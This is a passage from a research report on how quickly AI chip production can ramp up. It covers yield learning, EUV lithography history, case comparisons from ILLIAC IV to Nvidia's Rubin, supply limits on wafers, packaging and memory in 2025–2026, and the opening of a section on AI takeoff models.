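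By then the company faced a different shortage, of data-centre space. In June it forecast that this would cut its gross margin, excluding some accounting items, from 46.5% to between 36% and 38%. Feldman, the chief executive, called it "a grand irony" that after all the new technology, "buildings are the limiting factor" (Dina, *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites*, 2026). Huxiu estimated that month that Cerebras would have only about 43 megawatts of its own leased space by the end of 2026, enough for about 1,700 systems. By August the company had contracts for 600 megawatts (The Energy Mag, *Cerebras Systems Details Q2 2026 Results*, 2026), but many of those sites may not be ready for some time.

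The chip's design makes the shortage worse. According to Huxiu, it needs nearly three times as much coolant flow per kilowatt as Nvidia's standard design, so Cerebras can't simply move into a hall built for GPUs. Cerebras's prospectus also mentions expensive conversions, late openings and disputes with data-centre owners.

In November, Cerebras reported third-quarter core revenue of $230.9 million, up 70% from a year earlier, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*. Core revenue leaves out the effects of customers' share rights and some data-centre costs that Cerebras passes on. Cerebras also announced Microsoft as a customer, with the first revenue expected in early 2027. It had $26 billion in undelivered orders, much of it from OpenAI, and would need 28 years to earn that much at the third quarter's rate.

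24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) reports that revenue from hardware fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million, while revenue from cloud and other services rose by 265% to $141.9 million. Hardware revenue can fall without the factory making fewer machines, because Cerebras counts the whole price at once when it sells a system, but when it installs one for OpenAI in a data centre, the money arrives over three to five years. Revenue will therefore lag behind output during the expansion. EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026) gives a fourth-quarter forecast of $310 million to $330 million, which would be the largest jump of the year.

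Cerebras has at least avoided changing its chip during this period. The CS-4, unveiled in August 2026, combines three faster versions of the WSE-3 on the same 5-nanometre process, according to Sacra's *Cerebras Systems*.

TSMC is still the only company that can make the wafers, and moving to another foundry would mean redeveloping the wiring between patterns. Yet Cerebras has no long-term supply agreement with TSMC and buys nearly everything through individual orders. It warned investors that TSMC could cut deliveries at short notice, and that larger customers could persuade suppliers to serve them first. Nvidia, by contrast, has reserved its supplies years ahead. TSMC could probably fit in ten thousand wafers a year, since its large fabs start tens of thousands every month. But if the 5-nanometre lines fill up, a customer as small as Cerebras will have little influence over who gets the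 wafers.

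## What sets the length of a ramp-up

The machines described so far differ in too many ways for their histories alone to show what makes a ramp-up long or short. Research on factories helps because it can compare many production lines that make similar products and track each line's yield over time.

### Experiments or output

During a ramp-up, engineers don't yet understand the new process well, so yields are low. They can raise them with experiments, such as changing one setting on some of the wafers and comparing the results. But experiments use machine time that could have gone into chips to sell. Terwiesch and Bohn (2001), in *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up*, modelled this choice as a dynamic program, a method that finds the best decision for each period by weighing its immediate cost against its effect on every later period. A very simple program of this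 kind is

*V*ₜ(*y*) = max over *e* of [ *p*ₜ × *C* × (1 − *e*) × *y* + *V*ₜ₊₁(*y* + *g*(*e*)) ]

Here *V*ₜ(*y*) is the most the plant can earn from week *t* onwards if its yield is *y*. The plant can make *C* dies a week, each good die sells for *p*ₜ, and *e* is the share of capacity used for experiments. The first term is this week's sales, and the second is the value of starting next week with a yield that the experiments have raised by *g*(*e*).

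Suppose a plant makes 1,000 dies a week and 30% of them work. If it gives a tenth of its capacity to experiments for ten weeks, it loses 300 good dies. If the yield then rises to 40%, the plant gains 100 good dies a week and makes up the loss in three weeks. The experiments are worthwhile if the product sells for another year after that, but not if it sells for only two more weeks. Learning is therefore worth more early in a product's life, but early experiments also cost more, because a new product sells for its highest price at the start. If the price during those ten weeks were double the later price, the plant would need six weeks to make up the loss.

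Terwiesch and Bohn also included the speed of the line, since faster production causes more defects. If the same plant ran 20% faster and its yield fell from 30% to 24%, it would make 288 good dies a week, down from 300.

Yield matters most when a factory can sell everything it makes, as Bohn and Terwiesch showed in *The Economics of Yield-Driven Processes* using figures from hard disk drive manufacturing. Each extra good unit then brings in its full selling price, whereas in a factory with spare capacity it only saves the cost of making a replacement. AI chipmakers in 2026 can sell everything they make, so they have equally strong reasons to experiment to raise yield and to ship every wafer.

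### Yield learning in real fabs

The best field evidence comes from memory and logic fabs of the early 1990s. In *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996) used data collected by the University of California, Berkeley, from fabs worldwide. For eight processes that made the same type of memory chip, they assumed that every wafer cost $1,000 and used actual yields to calculate how much more each producer paid per working chip than the best one did. Before yield losses, a chip cost about $15. One early producer with a poor yield paid almost $14 more per chip, and another's yield was so low at first that its extra cost peaked at $1,466 per chip. The gaps narrowed, but some remained after three years. Prices fell so quickly, however, that entering the market late cost these firms more than starting with a poor yield, so a company can be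 right to begin production before its process is ready.

Fabs that started with many defects found it very hard to catch up, especially on the most advanced processes. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998), an earlier statistical analysis of the Berkeley data, found that yields also rose faster when managers assigned more engineers to experiments and problem-solving. It concluded that the learning curve came from deliberate work and was not a by-product of volume. The paper also found that each new process takes engineers away from older ones in the same fab, and that some knowledge is lost when a process moves from the development site to the factory. Fabs did better if the two sites were close together and had identical equipment.

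Appleyard and colleagues then compared two companies, using invented names for them. Supreme Technologies developed a memory process with more than a hundred steps, about 90% of them new, when 50–55% was typical. It expected to get the process running in its development fab within two years, but needed three. The small fab had only one each of several critical machines, so experiments had to wait, and the distant plant that packaged its test chips gave them low priority.

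Multiplex Electronics reused at least 70% of the steps from one process in the next. It made each new product on a familiar process first, and introduced a new process only with a smaller version of a product it already understood. It developed each process in a fab big enough for commercial production, where engineers from the high-volume factory came to work for six months to a year. After transferring the process to the factory, it expected the yield there to be within 1% of the development fab's.

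Two companies are too few to prove that new steps caused the delay. Supreme also changed the chip's design and switched to a factory that used a different wafer size. But its managers concluded that they had attempted too much at once, as Stephen Squires had concluded about ILLIAC IV.

Multiplex's approach also has drawbacks. The company took about six years to match equipment across its fabs, and the policy sometimes delayed the purchase of better machines. *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2004) studied the same trade-off mathematically. During a ramp-up, a firm is learning to run its existing process but also wants to improve it. Each change may eventually raise the yield, but it also gives the engineers something new to learn, so freezing the process for a while can make the ramp-up faster.

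### Units made and time passed

Many forecasts of manufacturing costs assume that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles, a pattern called Wright's law. Others assume a fixed percentage drop each year, as in Moore's law. If learning depends on the number of units made, a rush of orders for AI chips should speed it up, but if it depends on time, a rush will help much less.

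Ordinary production data can rarely settle the question. Suppose the cost of a chip is *c* = *a* × *x*^(−*b*), where *x* is the number made so far, and that this number grows exponentially, as *x* = *x*₀ × exp(*gt*). Then

*c* = *a* × *x*₀^(−*b*) × exp(−*bgt*)

which is also a steady exponential fall over time. Both laws fit equally well. Real production doesn't grow perfectly smoothly, but *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that adding up past production smooths out most of the fluctuations, so the two laws usually make similar forecasts.

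*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) estimates a learning rate of around 22% for chip foundries, using data from 2004 to 2019. Under Wright's law, this normally means that cost falls 22% each time cumulative production doubles. If cumulative production doubles every year, the result is identical to a fall of 22% a year. But if a boom made it double in three months, Wright's law would predict a 22% fall in those three months, while a rule based only on time would predict about 6%.

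Goldberg and colleagues used an economic model to infer costs from prices, so they did not measure yield directly, and their estimate is of little use for judging the first months of a new product. They also found that foundries learn from their work on other products and from foundries in other countries. A new TSMC customer can therefore benefit from what TSMC learned by making wafers that Nvidia and Apple paid for, which may be one reason Cerebras needed no factory experience of its own.

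The Second World War provides a cleaner test, because military demand determined how much American factories made, regardless of cost. Production also rose and then fell, according to a seminar summary from INET Oxford, an economics research institute, so cumulative output and time were less closely correlated than usual. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) found that experience and time contributed about equally to the fall in costs. Aircraft and ships are very different from chips, but the result makes it doubtful that orders alone can shorten a ramp-up in proportion to their size.

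In a fab, part of the calendar effect is the time it takes to see a result. Suppose a wafer takes about 16 weeks to make and test, and a problem needs five corrections, each of which engineers can find only after seeing the result of the previous one. The five rounds take 80 weeks, or about a year and a half. If the engineers also need three weeks to interpret each result, the total is 95 weeks, and instant, perfect analysis would save only 15 of them. Running ten times as many wafers would let the engineers test more ideas in each round, but it would not shorten the wait for each result.

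This example is close to a worst case. If engineers can see all five faults in the first batch, they can correct them together. They can also test partly finished wafers, as Multiplex did with more than 200 during a transfer, and fixing a fault in the last few layers may mean repeating only the last few weeks of processing. That may be why Blackwell's mask problem reportedly delayed Nvidia by about three months rather than a full round or more. The length of a ramp-up therefore depends heavily on how many faults stay hidden until engineers have fixed others, and nobody knows that number in advance.

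### EUV lithography, a new process

Most of the chips in the earlier sections were new designs for processes that factories already ran. A ramp-up can take much longer when the process itself is new, as it was with EUV lithography. Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, presented the first EUV images in 1986. According to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024), his audience seemed unwilling to believe them. In 1997 Intel led the creation of EUV LLC, a consortium that committed $250 million to research at American government laboratories. The consortium hoped to have a machine ready for use in a fab by 2004. ASML also began its own programme in 1997.

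ASML shipped its first two prototype EUV machines to research centres in Belgium and New York in 2006. The first needed more than 21 hours to expose one wafer, according to *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law*, a trade article. ASML shipped a pre-production machine to Samsung in 2010 and the first model it called a production system in 2013. Products with EUV-made chips first went on sale in 2019. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), ASML's own history, quotes Jos Benschop, who started the company's EUV programme, admitting that he had once expected volume production in 2006 and was "13 years late".

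The light source caused much of the delay in ASML's EUV machines. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. To make the light, a laser hits 50,000 tiny drops of molten tin a second, striking each one twice. ASML needed 250 watts of EUV light to expose 125 wafers an hour, and for years its sources fell far short. The mirrors, which everyone had expected to be the hardest part, were ready much sooner.

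Chipmakers also needed masks without defects, better light-sensitive films and new design software, and each of these affected the others. The weak light source probably slowed that work too. At 21 hours a wafer, a machine running nonstop would expose only about 400 wafers a year, so the makers of masks and films had very little to learn from. Supreme's engineers had the same problem with their one critical machine.

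Another reason, according to VerWey, is that chipmakers needed EUV less urgently because they kept finding ways to print smaller patterns with the previous generation of lithography. Money was sometimes short too. The US Department of Energy ended its EUV programme in the 1990s, and machines became much more expensive. Suppliers quoted $15 million to $20 million for one in 2001, but the price was $120 million in 2010. These were probably secondary causes, though, because volume production still took another seven years after Intel, Samsung and TSMC committed a total of $6 billion to ASML in 2012, partly for shares.

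Once the EUV machines worked well, their use grew quickly. Slides by the ASML engineer Fomenkov (2019), *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM*, show that the machines had exposed a total of about 2 million wafers by the end of 2017 and 4.5 million by 2019. By mid-2019, chipmakers had 38 machines of the newest model. Chipmakers are still learning to use EUV, since its yields lag behind those of older methods, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV's Future Looks Even Brighter*.

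The next version, High-NA, will be a useful comparison because it keeps the light source and changes mainly the optics. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* reports that ASML shipped the first one to Intel in December 2023 and that a production model takes 250 engineers six months to assemble on site. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* puts its use in volume manufacturing at 2025–2026. Even if that slips by several years, High-NA will have reached volume manufacturing much faster than the original did.

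### Twelve cases compared

The table uses the four dates from the start of the report. A dash means that the date is not public.

| Case | Project start | First working machine | First delivery to a user | Volume production and units reached | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILLIAC IV | 1966 | 1973, at reduced speed | 1975, for reliable service | Never; one built | Failed circuits and memory |
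| Trilogy | 1980 | Never | Never | Never | Low yield, then obsolescence |
| Connection Machine | 1983 | 1985 | 1986 | Never; about 150 of all models by 1994 | Few buyers, poor software |
| EUV machines | 1997, at ASML | 2006 | 2010, pre-production model | 2019; 38 of the newest model by mid-year | Light source |
| First TPU | 2013 | 2015 | 2015 | Number not public; about 2 million later TPUs in 2023 | Little need for millions of chips until the 2020s |
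| Graphcore | 2016 | By 2018 | 2018 | Never; perhaps 330 chips in 2022 | Software, few buyers |
| Groq | 2016 | By 2019 | 2020 | 108,000 chips planned by March 2025 | Software, then data-centre space |
| Cerebras | 2016 | 2019 | 2020 | Expansion began in 2026, from roughly 800 to 1,600 systems | Mounting and cooling, then weak demand |
| H100 | – | – | By October 2022 | 2023; about 4 million Hopper GPUs by October 2025 | Late rush of orders, then packaging |
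| Blackwell | – | By August 2024 | Late 2024 | Quarter to January 2025, about 300,000; 3 million by October 2025 | Mask, package and rack |
| Rubin | – | – | August 2026 | Quarter to October 2026, at most about 530,000 | Memory, networking, power and cooling |
| Jalapeño | 2024 | 2026 | Planned for end of 2026 | Planned for 2027 | Not yet known |

A short wait for the first delivery is most clearly associated with using an existing manufacturing process. ILLIAC IV, Trilogy and EUV all depended on manufacturing methods that nobody had mastered. ILLIAC IV took almost ten years to give reliable service, EUV took 13 years to reach a pre-production machine at Samsung, and Trilogy never delivered. Among projects with a public start date, those that used an existing process took four years or less, assuming Jalapeño keeps to its schedule. Cerebras is a partial exception because it had to invent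 its own mounting and cooling.

Standard parts helped the first Connection Machine and the first TPU only because the parts were already in production. The CM-5's microprocessor and Rubin's memory were also nominally standard, but both were new and arrived late.

Having working software made little difference to how soon companies first delivered hardware. Thinking Machines, Graphcore and Groq all delivered hardware that few customers could easily program, and their sales suffered afterwards.

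A guaranteed buyer could not make up for a process that didn't work. DARPA paid for ILLIAC IV throughout its development, and chipmakers ordered EUV machines years before they were usable. Having buyers lined up made more of a difference once the hardware worked. Blackwell and Rubin, which had orders waiting, ramped up much faster than the H100, and Cerebras began to expand quickly only after OpenAI's order.

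These patterns are suggestive, but twelve cases can't establish them. Four yes-or-no features can combine in 16 ways, which is more than the number of cases. Three of the cases are successive Nvidia products with mostly the same suppliers, so they shouldn't count as three independent tests.

The choice of start date changes some of the results. EUV took nine years to reach volume production counting from the pre-production machine, 22 from the start of ASML's programme, and 33 from Kinoshita's talk. Counting from 2006, when Google's engineers first discussed special hardware, would lengthen the TPU's ramp-up from 15 months to about nine years. Nvidia doesn't publish when it begins work on a GPU, so its ramp-ups look shorter than those of companies whose early years are public.

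Failures are also easy to miss. In 1997 an industry task force ranked EUV fourth among the candidates for the next generation of lithography, behind three rivals based on X-rays, electrons and ions. Companies spent years on these rivals before giving up. A table with all four would have three more rows ending in "never", and a forecaster in 1997 would probably have expected one of those three to win.

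The features tend to occur together, and some of them can result from success. Companies write software for a chip because it sells well, and buyers commit early to suppliers that have delivered before. The first TPU had all four features, so it can't show which mattered most.

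## Measurements of today's AI chip supply chain

Reserved capacity helped Nvidia ramp up Blackwell and Rubin within months, but that capacity is limited. Every AI chip needs wafers, memory and packaging that other products also need, so the growth of the supply chain limits their combined output. Estimates of that growth are rough because TSMC and its customers publish few of the relevant numbers.

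### Epoch AI's estimates for 2025

The most detailed public estimate comes from Epoch AI. It compared the world supply of advanced logic wafers (from 3- to 5-nanometre processes), HBM and CoWoS packaging with the amounts that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD used in 2025.

Epoch AI estimated the production of advanced logic wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from them by estimated wafer prices. TSMC makes about 90% of these wafers, so Epoch AI scaled the result up to include other producers, which gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers a year. It measured HBM in dollars, starting from the memory maker Micron's figures for the size of the market. For CoWoS, it took industry reports of monthly capacity at the end of each year and assumed steady growth in between, which gave 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. It also shifted each period back by several weeks, since a chip that ships in January used its wafer the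 previous autumn.

Epoch AI estimated how much silicon, memory and packaging the four companies used by multiplying their chip sales by the amount in each chip and allowing for yield. It added an estimate of the unsold chips and parts that Nvidia and AMD were holding. Most of these numbers are uncertain, so it gave each one a range and repeated the calculation with random values from those ranges.

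The four companies used more than 90% of CoWoS capacity and HBM, but only about 12% of advanced logic wafers (roughly 400,000). Epoch AI concluded that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production in 2025.

The evidence that production was near capacity is stronger for packaging than for memory. Epoch AI compared CoWoS use with capacity, so a share above 90% means the lines were nearly full. It compared HBM use with sales, and hardly anyone except AI chip designers buys HBM, so their share would be high even if the memory factories had room to spare. But the CoWoS result may be partly circular, because analysts sometimes estimate chip sales from packaging capacity.

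TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) provides figures for checking Epoch AI's 12% estimate. AI chips brought in a high-teens percentage of the company's $122 billion revenue in 2025, or about $22 billion. Advanced packaging for all chips brought in a little over $12 billion. Even if all of that came from AI chips, about $10 billion would remain for their wafers. At $20,000 each, that is 500,000 wafers, or 15% of world supply. TSMC's figure covers all AI chip designers, while Epoch AI counted four, so 12% looks about right or slightly low.

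### When AI would need every advanced wafer

If AI chips use only 12% of advanced wafers, their share could grow about eightfold before it reached 100%. Suppose that AI's use doubles every year while total supply grows by 14% a year, the rate at which TSMC expected the foundry industry's revenue to grow in 2026. After *n* years, AI's share would be

0.12 × (2 / 1.14)ⁿ

That gives 21% after one year, 37% after two and 65% after three. It reaches 100% after ln(1/0.12) / ln(2/1.14) ≈ 3.8 years, around spring 2029. Starting from 15% would bring that date forward by only five months, but changing the growth rates would move it much more.

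| Yearly growth in AI's use | Yearly growth in supply | Years until AI needs every wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 14% | 6.6 |
| 100% | 25% | 4.5 |
| 100% | 14% | 3.8 |
| 200% | 14% | 2.2 |

The 57% is close to the growth rate TSMC forecast in January 2026 for its AI chip revenue from 2024 to 2029. TSMC can't sell more than it makes, so its forecast partly reflects how much capacity it plans to build. The 25% comes from a chart of TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre capacity that an analyst cited on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). C.C. Wei, the company's chairman and chief executive, replied that both growth rates were now higher but declined to give new figures.

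### Why wafers ran short in 2026

Advanced wafers became scarce about three years before the 2029 date. In January 2026, Wei told investors that he had asked the large cloud companies whether they would have enough electricity for their AI chips. The companies replied that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck" and that he should solve that first.

TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches a planned level. On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei announced that the company would make an exception and add capacity for its 3-nanometre process, which was already more than three years old. In June, *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026) relayed a Taiwanese newspaper's report that this process had reached 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month and still could not meet demand. By September, 3-nanometre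 and 2-nanometre wafers and CoWoS packaging were all in short supply, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026).

A shortage can begin long before AI chips need all the factories' capacity, because other customers need chips too. Suppose the factories are full and produce 100 wafers, 12 for AI and 88 for phones, computers and other products. A year later, they can make 114. If demand for AI chips doubles to 24 wafers and other demand stays at 88, total demand is 112, which they can just meet. The year after that, they can make 130, but AI demand reaches 48 and total demand is 136. If other customers' demand grows by even 5% a year, the shortage starts after one year, when AI's share is only about a fifth. The 2029 date is when AI chips would need all the capacity, leaving none for other customers.

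AI companies could probably outbid phone makers for wafers, but TSMC doesn't auction them. Wei said in April that the company does not "play favorites", and in July that customers could not survive a four- or fivefold price increase. Even so, smartphones' share of TSMC's revenue has fallen. In the last quarter of 2025, it was 32% of $33.7 billion. By the third quarter of 2026, it was 21% of $46.7 billion, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. Revenue from phones fell by about 9% over that period, while revenue from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, rose by about 70%. Phone sales are seasonal, so the comparison somewhat overstates or understates the trend.

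AI chip designers have also been moving to the 3-nanometre process at the same time. Most of the AI chips that Epoch AI counted used 5-nanometre processes, but Google's Ironwood and AMD's MI350 use the 3-nanometre process, and Amazon has been taking more of that process's capacity. An average over both processes does not show this crowding. TSMC is converting some 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work. Epoch AI's 12% also leaves out the ordinary processors and networking chips that AI data centres need. Wei said that AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, were raising demand for those processors too.

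Nobody outside the industry knows how large the shortage is. An analyst on the July call assumed that demand for the newest processes exceeded supply by 30% to 50% and asked whether the gap could be much larger. Wei said only that it was "a very big gap". In October, after TSMC had expanded further, 郑 reported that Wei could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow.

Orders are a poor measure of demand, because a customer who expects to receive only part of an order has a reason to ask for more. Wei told analysts that he believed each customer's forecast, but added, "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." TSMC has a reason to tell investors that demand is strong, but it also plans to raise its capital spending from $40.9 billion in 2025 to between $60 billion and $64 billion in 2026, which would be a very expensive mistake if the demand were not real.

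### Packaging and memory

Packaging has grown much faster than wafer production and is still short.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | More than 130,000 (expected) | Supply-chain reports |
| 2027 | About 200,000 (target) | Supply-chain reports |

The last two rows come from 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), which relays what equipment makers said they had heard from TSMC. The original plan for 2026 was 110,000. Some in the industry hoped for 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of 2027, but AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC’s CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 260,000 as the plan for 2028. TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so all these figures are second-hand.

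On these numbers, capacity grew almost fivefold in two years and was on course to nearly double in 2026, partly because packaging lines are quicker to equip than fabs. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* that the equipment takes at least seven to nine months from order to production. In July TSMC had still not chosen suppliers for the 2027 orders, and the suppliers worried that they would deliver late.

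The headline *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) implies that fewer than one package in fifty fails, so almost all further growth in TSMC's CoWoS output has to come from new lines.

Counting wafers also overstates the growth in finished chips, because packages are getting bigger. TSMC now makes packages with five times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and is developing versions with about nine and 14 times that area, according to Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026). Judging by area alone, a 300 mm wafer fits about 16 packages of the current size but only about six of the largest. The actual numbers are lower because rectangular packages don't fill a round wafer. Each large package holds more computing power, so the number of packages understates what customers get.

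Wei said in July that packaging supply was so tight that it limited customers' growth, and he welcomed Intel's rival packaging method because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. So packaging and wafers were both limits in 2026, and a chip designer who got more of one would soon have run out of the other.

HBM supply is harder to measure. Micron's estimates, which Epoch AI used, put the market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Part of that increase may have come from higher prices or newer, more expensive types of memory, and spending doesn't show how many chips the supply could equip. Profits suggest that memory was very scarce by 2026. Wei joked that he was jealous of one memory company's 86% gross margin, compared with TSMC's 68%. Memory makers can rarely earn that much unless buyers have no alternative. In January, Wei had already expected phone and computer sales to grow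 very little because memory was so expensive.

The shortage has also spread to cheaper parts. AI data centres need many power-control chips, which factories make on decades-old processes. Wei listed these chips among the few older products in short supply. Packaging companies and foundries with older processes were raising prices, according to *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, 2026).

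### EUV machines and new fabs

To make many more advanced wafers, TSMC needs more of ASML's EUV machines. ASML's annual reports show sales of roughly 40 to 55 a year from 2021 to 2024. The number of wafers each machine can support depends on how many times each wafer must be exposed. A machine that exposes 125 wafers an hour and runs 70% of the time makes about 63,000 exposures a month. If a 3-nanometre wafer needs 32 exposures, near the middle of SemiAnalysis' estimate, one machine can support about 2,000 finished wafers a month.

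At that rate, 175,000 wafers a month would take nearly 90 machines, and one year of ASML's sales could add 80,000 to 110,000 wafers a month. TSMC would get only part of that, because Samsung, Intel and the memory makers also buy EUV machines, but newer machines are faster. EUV supply seems to allow strong growth, though not a sudden tenfold increase.

Epoch AI estimates that ASML's customers wait 12 to 18 months for delivery. The day before TSMC's July call, ASML announced that it would expand EUV production for 2028. On the call, TSMC's finance chief said that the company ordered equipment well in advance and foresaw no bottleneck in its expansion plans. That may be true, but those plans were too small to close the gap.

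ASML's next generation of EUV machines, High-NA, is unlikely to help soon. TSMC plans to start using them in 2030, when Wei expects them to be mature and cheap enough. They also print only half the area per exposure that current EUV machines do, which is awkward for AI chips with very large dies.

Fabs take longer to build than packaging lines, and how long they take varies by country. According to Epoch AI, US fabs built between 2010 and 2020 took about two and a half years from the start of construction. TSMC expected its Arizona fabs to take about three. Permits and other preparation can add years. Federal environmental reviews averaged about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch AI expected them to be less of an obstacle now. TSMC's schedules for its new 3-nanometre fabs allow a rough comparison with Taiwan and Japan.

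| Fab | Progress | Planned volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | Announced April 2026 | First half of 2027 |
| Tainan, a further fab | Announced October 2026 | First half of 2028 |
| Arizona, second fab | Building finished by January 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Japan, second fab | Construction under way by January 2026 | 2028 |

The first Tainan fab would take only about a year from its announcement, so TSMC had probably started work before then. The Arizona fab will need at least 18 months to get from a finished building to volume production, even though TSMC has moved the production date earlier. Installing the equipment and getting it to work can evidently take nearly as long as construction.

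A fab for an entirely new process takes even longer. Wei told analysts that there were "no shortcuts" and put the total at five to seven years, including process development.

TSMC also makes advanced wafers on its 2-nanometre process, which entered volume production at the end of 2025. TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) indicates the planned scale, and Wei expects yearly output to double in 2027. A chip designer would need another tape-out to move an existing product to this process, though.

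### Lead times and a forecast slowdown

In another study, using figures up to mid-2025, Epoch AI used delays like these to predict that growth in AI developers' computing power would soon slow. It estimated the lead time, from the decision to buy or build something until it is in use, for investments of different sizes by a single developer.

| Main limit | Developer's investment in computing | Lead time |
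|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a fab | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Building a new advanced fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From the top of the table to the bottom, investment rises about ten-thousandfold and lead time rises by four to five years, so each tenfold increase in investment adds roughly one year. This estimate is loose. When discussing how it could be wrong, Epoch AI compares four months per tenfold increase with eight months, both less than a year.

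In this argument, longer lead times slow growth because investors are cautious. Nobody knows how much money AI will earn, so they wait to see what one expansion earns before deciding whether to fund the next. Longer lead times extend that wait.

Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which probably had more than $15 billion worth of computing hardware, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth in a little over five years, around 2030. Because lead times grow with scale, Epoch AI instead expected this around 2035. A simple calculation gives a similar date. If a tenfold increase adds a year to the lead time, a 2.2-fold increase adds about a third of a year. So if the first 2.2-fold increase takes one year, the second takes 1.34 years, the third 1.68, and so on. OpenAI needs 5.3 such increases, which take a little over nine years in total.

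By late 2026 the slowdown had not appeared in spending. TSMC's capital spending grew by 37% in 2025 and should grow by about 50% in 2026. Its revenue grew by 36% in 2025, and in October it forecast growth of about 44% for 2026. CoWoS capacity was close to doubling for the second year in a row, and Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to October. The average forecast in a Bloomberg survey of analysts was that TSMC would spend $75 billion in 2027, only about 20% more than in 2026, but Wallstreetcn notes that such forecasts have kept rising. Goldman Sachs expected $85 billion and UBS $90 billion.

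Some of this growth came from higher prices. Sohail reported a planned 15% increase for 3-nanometre wafers, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes a possible 20% rise for packaging. Increases of that size can't account for a doubling of Nvidia's revenue. Equipment also costs more, as Wei said when explaining the larger budget, and 2-nanometre capacity costs substantially more to build than the same amount of 3-nanometre capacity. Spending 50% more therefore buys less than 50% more wafers.

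Epoch AI's lead time estimates have been fairly accurate. When TSMC decided in 2026 to make more 3-nanometre wafers, most of the new capacity was due in 2027 and 2028, which fits the estimate that upgrading a fab takes about two years. Epoch AI's assumption that investors wait between expansions is weaker. TSMC is planning 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six elsewhere over the next several years, and Nvidia has placed large advance orders before knowing what its next chips will earn.

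If companies overlap their projects in this way, a long lead time delays the first results but does not have to slow growth afterwards. If a fab takes four years to build and a company starts one every year, each twice as large as the last, the company gets no output for the first four years. After that, a fab twice the size of the previous one opens every year, just as it would if construction took one year. The risk is that the company will already have four more fabs under construction when it learns whether anyone wants the output of the first.

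It is too early to reject the forecast. Epoch AI was writing about the computing power of individual developers, who rarely publish how much they have. Chips that shipped in 2026 came mostly from fabs that TSMC planned years earlier, when AI companies were spending much less. The wafer shortage could still slow growth in 2027 and 2028, before most new fabs produce in volume, even if investors remain willing to pay.

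### Skilled labour

Each new fab needs experienced engineers to install its equipment and raise its yield, and spending more money doesn't quickly increase their number. In the chip factories that Hatch and Mowery studied, new processes took engineers away from older ones, and a company that opens many fabs at once may face the same problem on a larger scale. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (2025), Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt concluded that a shortage of skilled people would be an important limit over the following decade. They think it unlikely that manufacturing capacity alone will allow more than 10³⁶ floating-point operations in total by 2034, though they consider a large expansion from current levels plausible.

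That limit is extremely high. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3 × 10²² in a year of continuous use. Ten billion H100s, roughly 2,500 times as many GPUs as Nvidia sold in that generation, would do about 3 × 10³³ operations in ten years, or 0.3% of the limit. The result counts against theories in which AI needs an enormous amount of computation to transform the economy, but the limit would hardly restrict AI developers in the next few years.

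TSMC's expansion will test the labour limit at a more realistic scale. Wei said in January that defect density in Arizona was almost equal to that in Taiwan, so the company has transferred its skills to a new workforce at least once, but it now has to do so in several places at once.

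## Models of takeoff that include manufacturing delays

Takeoff models estimate how fast AI would improve if it gradually took over the work people have done so far in designing chips, planning fabs and deciding how much to spend on them. Some include the time it takes to turn a better design into chips.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Later models draw heavily on Davidson's 2023 model, which the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy published. It measures AI progress by the effective compute in the largest training run, which is the product of three things:

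effective compute = software × computing per dollar × dollars spent

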